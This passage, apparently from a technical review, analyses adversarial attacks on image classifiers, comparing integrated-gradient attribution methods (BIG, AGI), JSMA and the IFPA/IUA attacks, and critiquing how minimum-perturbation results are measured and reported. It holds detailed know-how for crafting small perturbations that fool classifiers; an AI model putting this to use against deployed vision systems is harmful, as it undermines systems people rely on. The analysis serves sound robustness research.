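Rounding raises a similar problem. Most attacks work with decimal numbers, while an ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the levels are about 0.004 apart, so any change of less than 0.002 disappears when the file is saved. A perturbation that changes every value by 0.001 can therefore change the network's label but be lost entirely in the saved file. Rounding can also move a point that only just crossed the boundary back to the correct side, and this is more likely the closer to the boundary an attack stops.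 A claim about image files therefore requires rounding the perturbed image first, checking its label again and then measuring the perturbation.

The sparse attacks are also measured in different units. Dong and colleagues count pixels in GreedyFool, while Cinà and colleagues count colour values in σ-zero. Each pixel has three colour values, so GreedyFool's median of 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 could be anywhere from 4 to 12 colour values.

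The choice of images can distort an average even more. Suppose one attack flips all four test images, with perturbations of size 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5, and another flips only the first three, with perturbations of size 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. Averaged over successful cases, the second attack looks much better, at 0.35 compared with 0.6, although it did worse on every image. The exact searches on the small MNIST network show the same effect: the Carlini–Wagner perturbations averaged 0.042 in the 38 cases that Reluplex finished and 0.063 in all 90.

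One remedy is to treat each failure as a perturbation of infinite size and report the median, as Cinà and colleagues do for σ-zero. In the example with four images, the medians are 0.35 for the first attack and 0.40 for the second, which puts them in the right order. Another remedy is to compare two attacks only on images where both succeed, and to report the success rates as well. Images that the network misclassified from the start also need a rule, because their minimum perturbation is zero and including them lowers every attack's average.

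Running an attack several times on each image and keeping the best result also lowers the reported perturbation size. Pintor and colleagues did this in one of their two comparisons, running each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points. In the other, they used one setting for the whole dataset. They consider the first comparison fairer to the attacks, since no attack suffers from a badly chosen setting, and the second more practical. A best-of-16 result for one attack is not comparable to a single run of another, even if both papers call the figure a minimum perturbation.

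## What a path-averaged gradient says about the decision boundary

Integrated gradients explain how a score changes between the baseline and the input, but an attacker needs to know how the score will fall between the input and the decision boundary. The two paths share only the input, and their slopes can be very different.

Completeness holds for any straight line, including the one from x to the perturbed input x + r. For the margin m, it gives

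m(x + r) − m(x) = a·r

where a is the gradient of the margin, averaged along that line. Unlike the first-order estimate, this equation is exact. But a depends on r, so an attacker who is still looking for r has to guess it. The gradient at x is one guess, and the average gradient on the path from the baseline to x is another. Attributions improve the direction of an attack only where the path average is the better guess.

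The path from the baseline to x is usually far longer than the distance from x to the decision boundary. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, searched for the boundary around ImageNet photographs and found it at an average L2 distance of about 0.55 on an ordinary ResNet-50. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and if their root-mean-square is 0.5, the image is about 194 away from a black one. On that path, 300 evenly spaced points would be 0.65 apart, so with the boundary at 0.55, every point except x itself is farther from x than the attacker needs to move. The average therefore consists almost entirely of gradients from those more distant images.

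### The cost of a wrong direction

How much does it cost to follow a direction other than the gradient's? Let g be the gradient of the margin at x, and d = m/‖g‖₂ the first-order L2 distance. If an attack moves a distance t in a direction at an angle θ to −g, the linear estimate of the margin falls by t·‖g‖₂·cos θ. For this to equal m, the attack needs

t = d / cos θ

An angle of 30° makes the perturbation 15% longer, 60° doubles it, and 80° makes it 5.8 times as long. At 90° the margin does not fall. In the earlier example with margin 2 and gradient (3, 4), an attack that lowers only the first input has a cosine of 3/5, so it needs a perturbation of length 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 instead of 0.4.

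In high dimensions, even a direction at a large angle to the gradient can be much better than a random one. The cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically around 1/√n, which is 1/388 for the colour image above. At 80° the cosine is about 0.17, which is dozens of times larger.

In L-infinity, the attack moves every input by the same amount ε, and only the signs matter. Let p be the share of inputs that move the right way. If wrong signs are equally common among steep and shallow inputs, the correct moves lower the margin by p·ε·‖g‖₁ and the wrong ones raise it by (1 − p)·ε·‖g‖₁. The difference has to equal m, so

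ε = (m / ‖g‖₁) / (2p − 1)

The perturbation is 25% larger when 90% of the signs are right than when all of them are, and twice as large when 75% are right. At the 68% agreement that Huang and Kong measured on ResNet50, it would be 2.8 times as large. At 50%, the attack makes no progress.

The formula can be badly wrong if the assumption about steep and shallow inputs fails, because it counts matching signs instead of adding up the slopes. Suppose six inputs with a slope of 1 move the right way and four with a slope of 0.1 move the wrong way. Then p is 0.6, and the formula predicts a perturbation five times as large as if all ten moved the right way. The perturbation actually needs to be only 14% larger, because the four errors hardly affect the margin. If the four wrong inputs are the steep ones instead, the margin rises and the attack never succeeds.

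To first order, no direction does better than the gradient, since neither cos θ nor p can exceed 1. An attack that follows attributions can produce a smaller perturbation only if the slopes change between x and the boundary, and the slopes along the path from the baseline to x resemble those changed slopes more than the gradient at x does.

### Networks without biases

In one class of networks, the path from the baseline contains no information beyond the gradient at x. A ReLU layer multiplies its input by weights, adds constants called biases, and sets negative results to zero. Without the biases, halving the input halves the output of every layer, and in general

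F(αx) = α·F(x) for every α ≥ 0

Along the line from zero to x, no ReLU switches on or off, so the gradient is the same at every point except possibly zero. The average gradient is then simply the gradient at x, and with a zero baseline

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved this result in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, including for networks with max or average pooling. For example, F = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) has the gradient (2, −1) at (2, 1) and at every other point on the straight path from zero. The attributions are (4, −1), which add up to F(2, 1) = 3.

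If all inputs are positive, multiplying by xᵢ does not change any sign. An attacker who steps against the signs of the attributions therefore takes the same step as FGSM for the same score, but uses 20 to 300 times as much computation. In L2, multiplying by xᵢ can make the direction worse. With the gradient (3, 4) and the input (1, 0.1), the attributions are (3, 0.4), because the second input is nearly black. Their cosine with the gradient is 0.70, so following them requires a 43% larger L2 perturbation, to first order, for the same change in score.

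The path also never crosses the decision boundary. All logits shrink in proportion as the image darkens, so the label stays the same until the image is completely black and all logits are zero. Hesse and colleagues confirmed this with AlexNet on ImageNet. Lowering the contrast sharply reduced the ordinary network's accuracy but did not change the accuracy of the version without biases.

They also trained three networks with and without biases, and measured the average relative difference between integrated gradients and input times gradient:

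| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small remaining differences come from replacing the integral with a sum. In ordinary networks, the two attributions differ greatly, so integrated gradients contain information that the gradient at x lacks. The experiment does not test whether this information points towards the boundary.

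### Two saturated inputs

Biases allow a score to level off. In the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1), the two constants create the plateau above x = 1. Whether an attribution helps an attacker on such a plateau depends on where the decision boundary is.

Take the input (2, 1), the baseline (0, 0), inputs that cannot go below zero, and one of these two margins:

m_A = min(x₁, 1) + 0.5·x₂ − 0.6

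m_B = 3·min(x₁, 0.5) + x₂ − 1.7

For m_A, the margin at (2, 1) is 0.9 and the gradient is (0, 0.5). Following the gradient lowers only x₂, and the margin is still 0.4 when x₂ reaches its minimum of 0. Recomputing the gradient does not help, because the slope for x₁ is zero throughout the plateau.

The attribution of x₁ is 1, as in the one-variable example, and that of x₂ is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. They add up to 1.5, the rise in the margin from −0.6 to 0.9. An attack that moves in the direction opposite to (1, 0.5) reaches the boundary at (0.48, 0.24), after a distance of 1.70. This is the shortest route, because below x₁ = 1 the boundary is the line x₁ + 0.5·x₂ = 0.6, and (1, 0.5) is perpendicular to it.

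For m_B, the margin at (2, 1) is 0.8 and the gradient is (0, 1). Lowering x₂ to 0.2 reaches the boundary by the shortest route, a distance of 0.8. The attributions are (1.5, 1), so an attack that follows them also lowers x₁, which does not change the margin on the plateau. This attack reaches the boundary at (0.8, 0.2) after a distance of 1.44, which is 1.8 times the shortest distance. The cosine formula gives exactly this ratio because the slopes do not change along the way.

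| | m_A | m_B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (2, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| Attributions | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 1) |
| L2 distance along the gradient | never arrives | 0.80 |
| L2 distance along the attributions | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Smallest L2 distance | 1.70 | 0.80 |

m_A and m_B differ in whether the attack has to leave the plateau. With m_A, every legal boundary point has x₁ below 1, where there is a slope that shows up in the gradients along the baseline path but not in the gradient at x. With m_B, the nearest boundary point is on the plateau, where the gradient at x is correct. The attacker cannot determine which case applies from the attributions alone, since x₁ gets the most credit in both.

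A single forward pass can show whether the gradient step is enough. The attacker takes the first-order step along the gradient with a small overshoot, clips the result to the legal range and checks the label. The label flips with m_B, but with m_A the attack gets stuck at (2, 0). Attributions are worth computing only when the attack gets stuck. An attack that follows them from the start has to compute them for every input, including those where they make the perturbation larger.

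The direction for m_A is perfect partly because of the input chosen. The attributions (1, 0.5) point straight back to the baseline, so the attack retraces the path along which they were computed. From (2, 2), the attributions are (1, 1), and the route along them is 5% longer than the shortest one, which is still a good result where the gradient fails altogether.

In L-infinity, stepping against the signs of the attributions gives the minimum perturbation in both examples, with size 1.4 for m_A and 0.8 for m_B. For m_B, moving x₁ along with x₂ does not help, but it does not increase the largest single change either. A wrong sign would make the perturbation larger than necessary. For example, if the score for x₁ fell slightly after its peak instead of staying flat, its attribution would still be positive, but lowering x₁ from 2 would at first raise the margin.

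### The effect of the baseline

A different baseline can remove the advantage in m_A. With the baseline (3, 3), the path to (2, 1) stays on the plateau, so x₁ gets an attribution of zero, the same as its gradient. The attribution of x₂ is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. This is correct as an explanation, because lowering x₂ from 3 to 1 reduced the margin by 1. But an attacker who steps against the sign of the attribution will raise x₂, which raises the margin.

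The cause is the factor xᵢ − bᵢ in the definition, which is negative for every input below its baseline value. These inputs are all the non-white pixels if the baseline is white, and the darker pixels if it is grey. The same can happen with a "zero" baseline, because many image networks first subtract an average colour. Zero then stands for that colour rather than black, and darker pixels have negative values. An attacker can avoid the problem by leaving out the factor and using the sign of the average gradient. This makes no difference with a black baseline and pixel values above zero.

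Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline, pixels that are exactly black get zero attribution. An attack based on these attributions leaves those pixels unchanged, even if brightening them would be the quickest way to change the label. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, so the attack can darken or brighten the digit's strokes but cannot draw new ones on the background. The average gradient can be nonzero at black pixels, so an attack that uses it directly can change them too.

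Wang, Fredrikson and Datta show how much the baseline's colour affects attributions in photographs of dogs. A baseline of the opposite colour to the dog gives more of the dog's pixels non-zero attributions, while one of the same colour shifts attribution to the background. In one photograph of a black dog and a white dog, the choice between a black and a white baseline affects which dog appears to explain the label "Labrador retriever". An attacker who picks pixels by attribution would therefore change different parts of the picture depending on the baseline, even though the network and its decision boundary are the same.

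### Paths that end at the boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta propose boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), which use the adversarial example nearest to x as the baseline. The formula stays the same, but the path now covers the segment that matters to an attacker. For m_B, the nearest boundary point is (2, 0.2), so x₁ gets an attribution of 0 and x₂ gets all of the 0.8. For m_A, it is (0.48, 0.24), so x₁ gets 0.52 of the 0.9 and x₂ gets 0.38. Unlike attributions from a black baseline, these distinguish the two cases. However, computing them requires the nearest boundary point, which already gives the attacker the smallest perturbation.

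The argument for BIG comes from the geometry of ReLU networks. The gradient at x is perpendicular to the boundary that the network would have if it stayed linear beyond the region around x. The actual boundary may lie in another region and have a different orientation. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta point out that iterative attacks usually beat FGSM, which suggests that this mismatch is common.

They also prove a condition under which the gradient at x is good enough. Suppose the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, and the nearest boundary point is a distance d from x. Then the gradients at the two points differ by at most λd. If λd is half the length of the gradient at x, the angle between them is at most 30°. For a flat boundary perpendicular to the gradient at the boundary point, following the gradient at x would make the perturbation at most 15% longer than the minimum, by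 the cosine formula. So the plain gradient works well when the boundary is close or the network is smooth, and a path average can then improve on it only a little.

BIG uses the gradient of the predicted class's score, which is less suited to attacks when there are several classes. The boundary between two classes is where their scores are equal, so the gradient of the difference between the scores is perpendicular to it. An attacker should therefore apply the method to that difference, the margin.

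Since an exact search is impractical, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta ran PGD with several budgets, then Carlini–Wagner, then AutoPGD (the APGD of the benchmarks above), and kept the closest adversarial example. Here are the average L2 distances and the success rates for four ResNet-50 networks:

| Network | PGD alone | With Carlini–Wagner added | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.549 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
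| ImageNet, trained to resist L2 attacks | 2.870 | 2.617 | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.412 | 0.120 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist L2 attacks | 1.288 | 1.096 | 99.9% |

Adding AutoPGD did not reduce any of the averages. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PGD alone stopped more than three times as far from the image as necessary, so attributions based on its endpoints would have described the wrong stretch of the path. When no attack succeeded, as for 28% of the images on the ordinary ImageNet network, the procedure used the last point PGD had reached, so the path for those images does not end at a boundary.

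Wang, Fredrikson and Datta tested whether ordinary attributions describe the nearby boundary by measuring the L2 distance between integrated gradients from a fixed baseline and BIG. On ImageNet, the distance was 17.07 for the ordinary network and 0.69 for the one trained to resist L2 attacks. They conclude that attributions on resistant networks capture the boundary better. The comparison is less clear than it looks because such training also tends to make gradients smaller, which reduces the distance between any two attributions. For an attacker, the angle between the integrated gradients and BIG would be more informative.

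Their main experiment tested explanations rather than attacks. In 1,500 ImageNet photographs with a box drawn around the object, they measured how much of the attribution fell inside the box. On the ordinary ResNet-50, 54% of the positive attribution from BIG was inside, compared with 50% for integrated gradients and 47% for the plain gradient. The gradient at the boundary point alone also scored 47%, so the improvement came from the path and not just its endpoint.

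The methods differed much more in the share of attribution inside the box that was positive, which was 87% for BIG and about 50% for integrated gradients and the plain gradient. An attack moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the true class's score, so the product of change and slope tends to be positive everywhere, including in the background. This probably explains the difference, rather than BIG being better at finding the object. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta themselves suggest that the choice of reference point may explain part of the result. A perturbation can be small without being on the object, so none of these scores shows that BIG would help an attack.

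### Adversarial gradient integration

Adversarial gradient integration (AGI) integrates gradients along the path an adversarial attack takes. In *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) wanted to remove both the hand-picked baseline and the straight-line path. They argue that a network decides in the feature space of its last hidden layer, and that a straight line there is usually a curve in pixel space.

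The algorithm picks a wrong class i and repeats the following step until the network returns that class or a maximum number of steps is reached:

d = ε · sign(∇fⁱ(x))

AGIⱼ ← AGIⱼ − dⱼ × ∂fᵗ(x)/∂xⱼ

x ← x + d

Here fⁱ is the output for the wrong class and fᵗ the output for the true class. The image moves exactly as in a targeted I-FGSM attack without a budget. At each step, the algorithm also records a first-order estimate of how much each pixel's change lowered the true class's output. It repeats this for a random sample of wrong classes and adds up the results. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that completeness also holds for curved paths, so with small enough steps the estimates from one run add up to the total fall in the true class's output.

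AGI takes its path from an attack, so it also fails where the attack fails. With m_A, the steps would lower x₂ to zero and stop there, because the slope in x₁ is zero on the plateau. AGI would therefore not show that x₁ matters, while integrated gradients from a black baseline do.

The path also does not end at the nearest adversarial example. Pan and colleagues define a targeted adversarial example as the closest one, but their algorithm stops at the first one it reaches, and they used a step size of 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single step on a 224 × 224 colour image has an L2 length of about 19 before clipping. This is about 35 times the average distance at which Wang, Fredrikson and Datta found the boundary, though they used a different network. An attacker who wants to use AGI to refine a small perturbation would need much smaller steps.

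Pan and colleagues evaluated AGI on 1,000 ImageNet images with two scores. The insertion score measures how quickly the network recognises the picture as pixels are added to a blank image, highest attribution first, so higher is better. The deletion score measures how long the network keeps recognising the picture as pixels are removed in the same order, so lower is better.

| Network and score | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | AGI, 1 wrong class | AGI, 20 wrong classes |
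|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, insertion | 0.294 | 0.537 | 0.408 | 0.561 |
| ResNet152, insertion | 0.262 | 0.407 | 0.405 | 0.503 |
| Inception v3, deletion | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| ResNet152, deletion | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.060 |

AGI with 20 classes had the best insertion scores, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it is better at detecting the object. But integrated gradients had the best deletion scores and AGI with 20 classes the worst, and deletion is closer to what an attacker does. Pan and colleagues give little weight to very low deletion scores because removing pixels can fool a network in the same way as an adversarial perturbation. That is a good reason to discount these scores when testing explanations, but an attacker is looking for this effect. Deletion still replaces whole pixels, and it does not measure how small a change could be and still fool the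 network.

Researchers still disagree about the shape of the path. When Pan and colleagues replaced their curve with a straight line to the same adversarial examples, the attributions became more scattered. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta object that PGD's path is extremely irregular and that a curved path can assign different attributions to two interchangeable inputs. In their box test on the ordinary ResNet-50, 48% of AGI's positive attribution fell inside the box, compared with 54% of BIG's. *ABE* (2025) also objects that AGI follows the boundary of a single network, and says that a later method, AttEXplore, gives more consistent attributions across networks. That consistency would matter more for transfer attacks than for finding the smallest white-box perturbation.

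Some of the movement along any path may also have no effect on the score. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes a method called IDGI that splits each step into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. To first order, the perpendicular part does not change the score, but it does change how the credit is divided among the pixels, so IDGI leaves it out. The same kind of perpendicular movement makes a perturbation longer by a factor of 1/cos θ.

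### Removing pixels with little credit

Once an attack has found a perturbation r, completeness offers a way to thin it out. On the straight line from x to x + r, the credit of input i is

cᵢ = −rᵢ × (average slope of the margin with respect to input i)

and the credits add up to m(x) − m(x + r), the total fall in the margin. If the attack went past the boundary, it has some slack, equal to −m(x + r). The attacker can sort the inputs by credit and restore those with the least to their original values, as long as the sum of the restored credits stays below the slack.

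Suppose an attack lowers both inputs by 0.6 for the linear margin with value 2 and gradient (3, 4). The credits are 1.8 and 2.4, and the margin falls to −2.2. The slack of 2.2 is enough to restore the first input, which leaves the margin at −0.4, but not the second, which would raise the margin to 0.2. Restoring the smallest change first, as GreedyFool does, gives no basis for choosing between the inputs, because both changed by the same amount.

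Restoring inputs mainly helps reduce L0, the number of changed inputs. Restoring the first input and shortening the remaining change to the boundary gives a perturbation of (0, −0.5), which changes one input and has an L2 norm of 0.5. Using all the slack to shorten both changes lowers the L2 norm to 0.40 but leaves two inputs changed. A perturbation that already ends at the boundary has almost no slack, so the attacker can only restore inputs with negligible or negative credit unless the other changes grow.

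For a network, the sum of credits only estimates the margin after a removal, since restoring one input changes the slopes of the others. Suppose the margin is min(x₁, x₂) − 0.5 and the attack moves the input from (1, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.5). The credits are 0.3 and 0.2 and the slack is 0.1, so neither input can be restored under the rule. Yet restoring x₂ leaves the margin at −0.1, because the minimum is still x₁ = 0.4. It is therefore better to use the credits to choose the order in which to try removals, and to check the label with a forward pass after each one.

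The support for this rule is a derivation, and the closest experiment concerns much larger changes. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, trained generative networks to redraw an image so that a classifier assigned it to another class. They computed integrated gradients along the line between the original and the redrawn image, copied the highest-ranked pixels of the original back into the redrawn one, and scored how quickly the original class returned, with 1 as a perfect score. They compared this ranking with three others: the change times the slope at the redrawn image only, the size of the change, and ordinary integrated gradients.

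| Images | Path between the two images | Slope at one end | Size of change | Ordinary IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Fly synapses | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Shapes, odd or even number of triangles | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Shapes, which kind is missing | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Integrated gradients worked better on all four image sets with the redrawn image as the baseline than with a fixed one. But it clearly outperformed ranking pixels by the size of their change only on the synapse images, where the redrawn image also differs in many ways that do not affect the class. Adversarial perturbations might resemble that case, since attacks such as PGD change pixels that contribute very little. But Eckstein and colleagues smoothed the selected pixels into patches, and their images differ by whole strokes and shapes, so we cannot tell from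 their scores how many scattered pixels an attacker could restore.

Work on sparse perturbations has used other measures of importance. *AutoAdversary* (2022) notes that attacks generally measure a pixel's importance by its gradient and the size of its change, and instead trains a neural network to select the pixels while it optimises the perturbation. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) restricts an attack to different combinations of image regions and measures the L2 or L-infinity norm the attack needs. It then credits each region with the average reduction in that norm when the attack can also change that region. This is closer to what a minimum-norm attacker needs than credit for a fall in the score. But each combination of regions requires a new attack, so the method assigns credit to regions rather than single pixels.

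## Using attributions to choose which inputs to change

An attack that aims to change as few inputs as possible has to decide which inputs to change and by how much. It can rank the inputs by importance to choose which to change, then use an ordinary optimiser to find the amounts. The earliest attack of this kind ranked inputs by local derivatives. Integrated gradients can replace these derivatives, and the question is whether they pick better inputs.

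### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted attack. It starts from the Jacobian, a table with the slope of every class's score with respect to every input. For a target class t, raising an input helps if it increases the target's score Fₜ and decreases the total of the other scores. JSMA therefore gives input i the value

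Sᵢ = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, summed over all classes j other than t

and sets this to zero if the target's slope is negative or the sum is positive. A mirror-image formula finds inputs to lower.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so on images of digits JSMA searches for pairs. Suppose one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, and another has slopes of −0.5 and −3. Each pixel fails one condition, but their summed slopes, 4.5 and −2.9, meet both.

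The attack raises the best pair of pixels by a fixed amount, recomputes the Jacobian at the new image and looks for the next pair. It stops when the network returns the target class or a set number of pixels have changed. With the amount set to 1, every chosen pixel becomes white in one step. On LeNet, an early digit-recognition network, JSMA reached the target class in 97.10% of cases and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. These perturbations are sparse but not small in other norms. If 32 pixels each change by 1, the L2 norm is about 5.7, more than three times that of Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations.

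Papernot and colleagues generated each example in less than a second, yet the 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples* calls JSMA very slow. Image size probably explains the difference. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, while a 224 × 224 colour image has about 11 billion pairs of values.

According to the survey, the original attack used logits for F, while Carlini and Wagner used the softmax probabilities. This changes the ranking because probabilities always add up to 1. The other classes' slopes therefore add up to minus the target's slope, and Sᵢ is the square of the target's slope. Every pixel that raises the target's probability then passes both conditions, so the main reason for searching in pairs disappears.

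*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) added several variants of JSMA, including an untargeted one. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats the saliency map, like the loss function and the norm, as an interchangeable part of an attack, and rewrites DeepFool as a saliency map. In this framework, an attacker can replace JSMA's map with integrated gradients and leave the rest of the attack unchanged, though the best-known attempt to use integrated gradients for this purpose changed much more.

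### IFPA and IUA

Wang and colleagues proposed two untargeted attacks under the name IWA. Both rank the inputs by integrated gradients of the true class's logit Z, and both then minimise

Z(x′) + c · ‖x′ − x‖ₚ, with p = 1 or 2

where x′ is the perturbed input and the constant c sets the weight of the distance. IFPA, the "finite point" attack, changes a number of inputs k that the attacker sets beforehand:

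1. Copy the clean input x to x′.
2. Compute the integrated gradients at x.
3. Find the k inputs with the highest attributions, and make a mask M that is 1 for these inputs and 0 for all others.
4. Compute the objective at x′ and let Adam, a standard optimiser, turn its gradient into a step.
5. Multiply the step by M, so that only the k chosen inputs move, and subtract it from the input.
6. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1, and go back to step 4 until the set number of iterations is over.

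If k is too small, the attack fails, and if k is too large, it changes inputs unnecessarily. IUA, the "universal" attack, doesn't need a preset k. It sorts all inputs by attribution and starts with a mask that contains only the top one. If the optimiser cannot flip the label, IUA adds the next input to the mask and tries again, until the label is wrong.

Carlini and Wagner's penalty vanishes once the label has flipped, so the optimiser then only shrinks the perturbation. The IWA objective keeps decreasing as the original class's logit falls, even after the flip. Suppose this logit is linear with gradient (3, 4) and the other class's logit is constant. Moving a distance s against the gradient changes the L2 objective by (c − 5)·s. If c is below 5, the optimum is as far away as the legal range allows, and if c is above 5, it is the clean input. No value of c puts it at the decision boundary.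 IUA's perturbations stay small because it stops at the first change of label, while the number and size of IFPA's steps limit its perturbations.

Attributing the true class's logit can also select inputs that don't help the attack. An input that raises the "cat" and "dog" logits equally gets a high attribution for "cat", but lowering that input does not bring the image closer to the boundary between the two classes. JSMA takes the other classes into account, and an IG attack could do the same by attributing the margin between the true class's logit and another class's.

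The L1 distance has no derivative where a change is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues deal with this through the proximal operation

prox(v) = sign(v) · max(|v| − λ, 0)

which moves every change towards zero by λ and removes those that are smaller. With λ = 0.1, the changes (0.25, −0.4, 0.05) become (0.15, −0.3, 0). Normally an algorithm applies this operation after each gradient step. The IWA listings contain no such step and simply leave the L1 term in the objective that Adam differentiates, so it is unclear how the operation entered the experiments.

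The listings have two other oddities. In step 5, the formula subtracts the step from the clean x instead of the current x′. As printed, each iteration discards the change made by the previous one, so no input can move much further than a single step. This is probably a slip, since a later paper by the same lead authors updates the current point, but anyone who codes the attack from the listing will get a different attack. In the text, IUA adds an input once per round, but in the listing it adds one after every step of the inner loop. With small steps, the listed version would let in many more inputs before the label flips.

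### What a fixed ranking can miss

Both attacks compute the ranking once, at the clean image. JSMA recomputes its ranking after every change, and the difference can cost inputs. Take the margin

m = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3·x₃ − 0.5

at the input (1, 0.9, 1), with a baseline of zero. On the path from the baseline x₁ is always larger than x₂, so the attributions are 1, 0 and 0.3. IUA lowers x₁ first, which only brings the margin from 0.8 down to 0.7, because x₂ takes over as the maximum. It adds x₃ next, and the margin is still 0.4. Only when it reaches x₂, the last input on the list, does the label flip. An attack that recomputes the gradient after lowering x₁ sees that x₂ now has the steepest slope, and needs two inputs instead of three.

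At best, IUA therefore finds the smallest set of top-ranked inputs that makes the attack succeed when changed. If the useful inputs rank 1st, 2nd and 40th, it changes all of the top 40. Unlike GreedyFool, it has no removal stage to restore the other 37.

The ranking also depends on how much room each input has. When an attack may change a pixel by any legal amount, the pixel's value to the attacker is its slope times the distance it can move. Here are three pixels in a linear margin, with a black baseline:

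| Pixel | Value | Slope of the margin | Attribution | Largest possible fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.7, by darkening |
| B | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2, by darkening |
| C | 0.05 | −4 | −0.2 | 3.8, by brightening |

Ranking pixels by the steepness of the slope puts B ahead of A, but B is almost black already, so A should come first. Integrated gradients avoid this mistake because the attribution includes the distance to black, which is an advantage over the plain gradient for sparse attacks. But they rank C last, although brightening C would have the largest effect. Multiplying each slope by how far the pixel can move in the direction that helps the attack gives the right order for a linear margin, and it takes a single gradient computation.

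### The reported results

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and NSL-KDD, a set of network-traffic records with 122 values each and five classes. Their networks correctly classified 95.38%, 95.36% and 78.96% of the test inputs, respectively. IFPA had to change 10 values to succeed on more than 90% of the traffic records. With the L2 penalty, it had to change 55 values on MNIST and about 190 of the 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

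They compared IUA with FGSM, BIM (I-FGSM), DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and PGD. These are the averages for both versions of IUA and three of the baselines:

| Data and attack | Success rate | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, IUA with L1 | 93.43% | 4.63 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| NSL-KDD, IUA with L2 | 93.38% | 4.84 | 1.24 | 0.49 |
| NSL-KDD, FGSM | 86.67% | 60.75 | 5.89 | 0.76 |
| NSL-KDD, DeepFool | 44.00% | 58.16 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
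| NSL-KDD, Carlini–Wagner | 90.10% | 121.78 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| MNIST, IUA with L1 | 96.68% | 333.26 | 678.52 | 31.31 |
| MNIST, IUA with L2 | 99.27% | 82.71 | 129.70 | 14.60 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 63.02% | 746.26 | 597.01 | 21.85 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 54.00% | 784.00 | 433.77 | 19.07 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 99.22% | 773.99 | 446.21 | 19.83 |
| CIFAR-10, IUA with L1 | 78.00% | 347.74 | 1,042.01 | 41.94 |
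| CIFAR-10, IUA with L2 | 83.24% | 283.46 | 235.52 | 26.76 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 58.25% | 3,072.00 | 2,214.83 | 50.74 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 52.63% | 3,072.00 | 2,188.91 | 51.20 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 91.59% | 3,055.07 | 2,121.59 | 50.19 |

On MNIST, IUA with the L2 penalty beats every baseline in all four columns, and Wang and colleagues conclude that its perturbations are minimal. On CIFAR-10 it again has the smallest perturbations but fails on 17% of images, compared with 8% for Carlini–Wagner, which they consider tolerable for such small changes. On the traffic records IUA changes far fewer values, but its perturbations are twice as large as Carlini–Wagner's in L1 and three times as large in L2, so even on these figures they are smallest only in the number of values changed.

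### Are these perturbations minimal?

On MNIST, IUA's perturbations have an average L1 norm of 129.70 spread over 82.71 values. That is 1.57 per value, which is impossible if pixels run from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues must therefore have standardised the images by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST. On the 0-to-1 scale, IUA changes each chosen pixel by roughly 0.48 on average, almost half the way from black to white. Its L2 norm on that scale is about 4.5, and Carlini–Wagner's is about 6.1.

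Clipping to the range from 0 to 1, as stated, does not suit standardised pixel values. Black is negative after standardisation, so this clipping would raise every black pixel and change hundreds of values in each digit. On average only 83 values changed, so the experiments almost certainly used other limits. The tables do not show whether the perturbed images stayed within the valid pixel range.

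A bigger problem is that the baselines did badly. DeepFool succeeded on only 44% to 54% of inputs, although even its poorly ranked implementation in AttackBench flipped nearly every label. Measured in L2, Carlini–Wagner's perturbations were only 1% smaller than one-step FGSM's on CIFAR-10 and 9% smaller on MNIST. Both results suggest poor settings or faulty implementations. IUA beat these versions of the attacks, but we can't infer much from that about how it compares with properly tuned ones.

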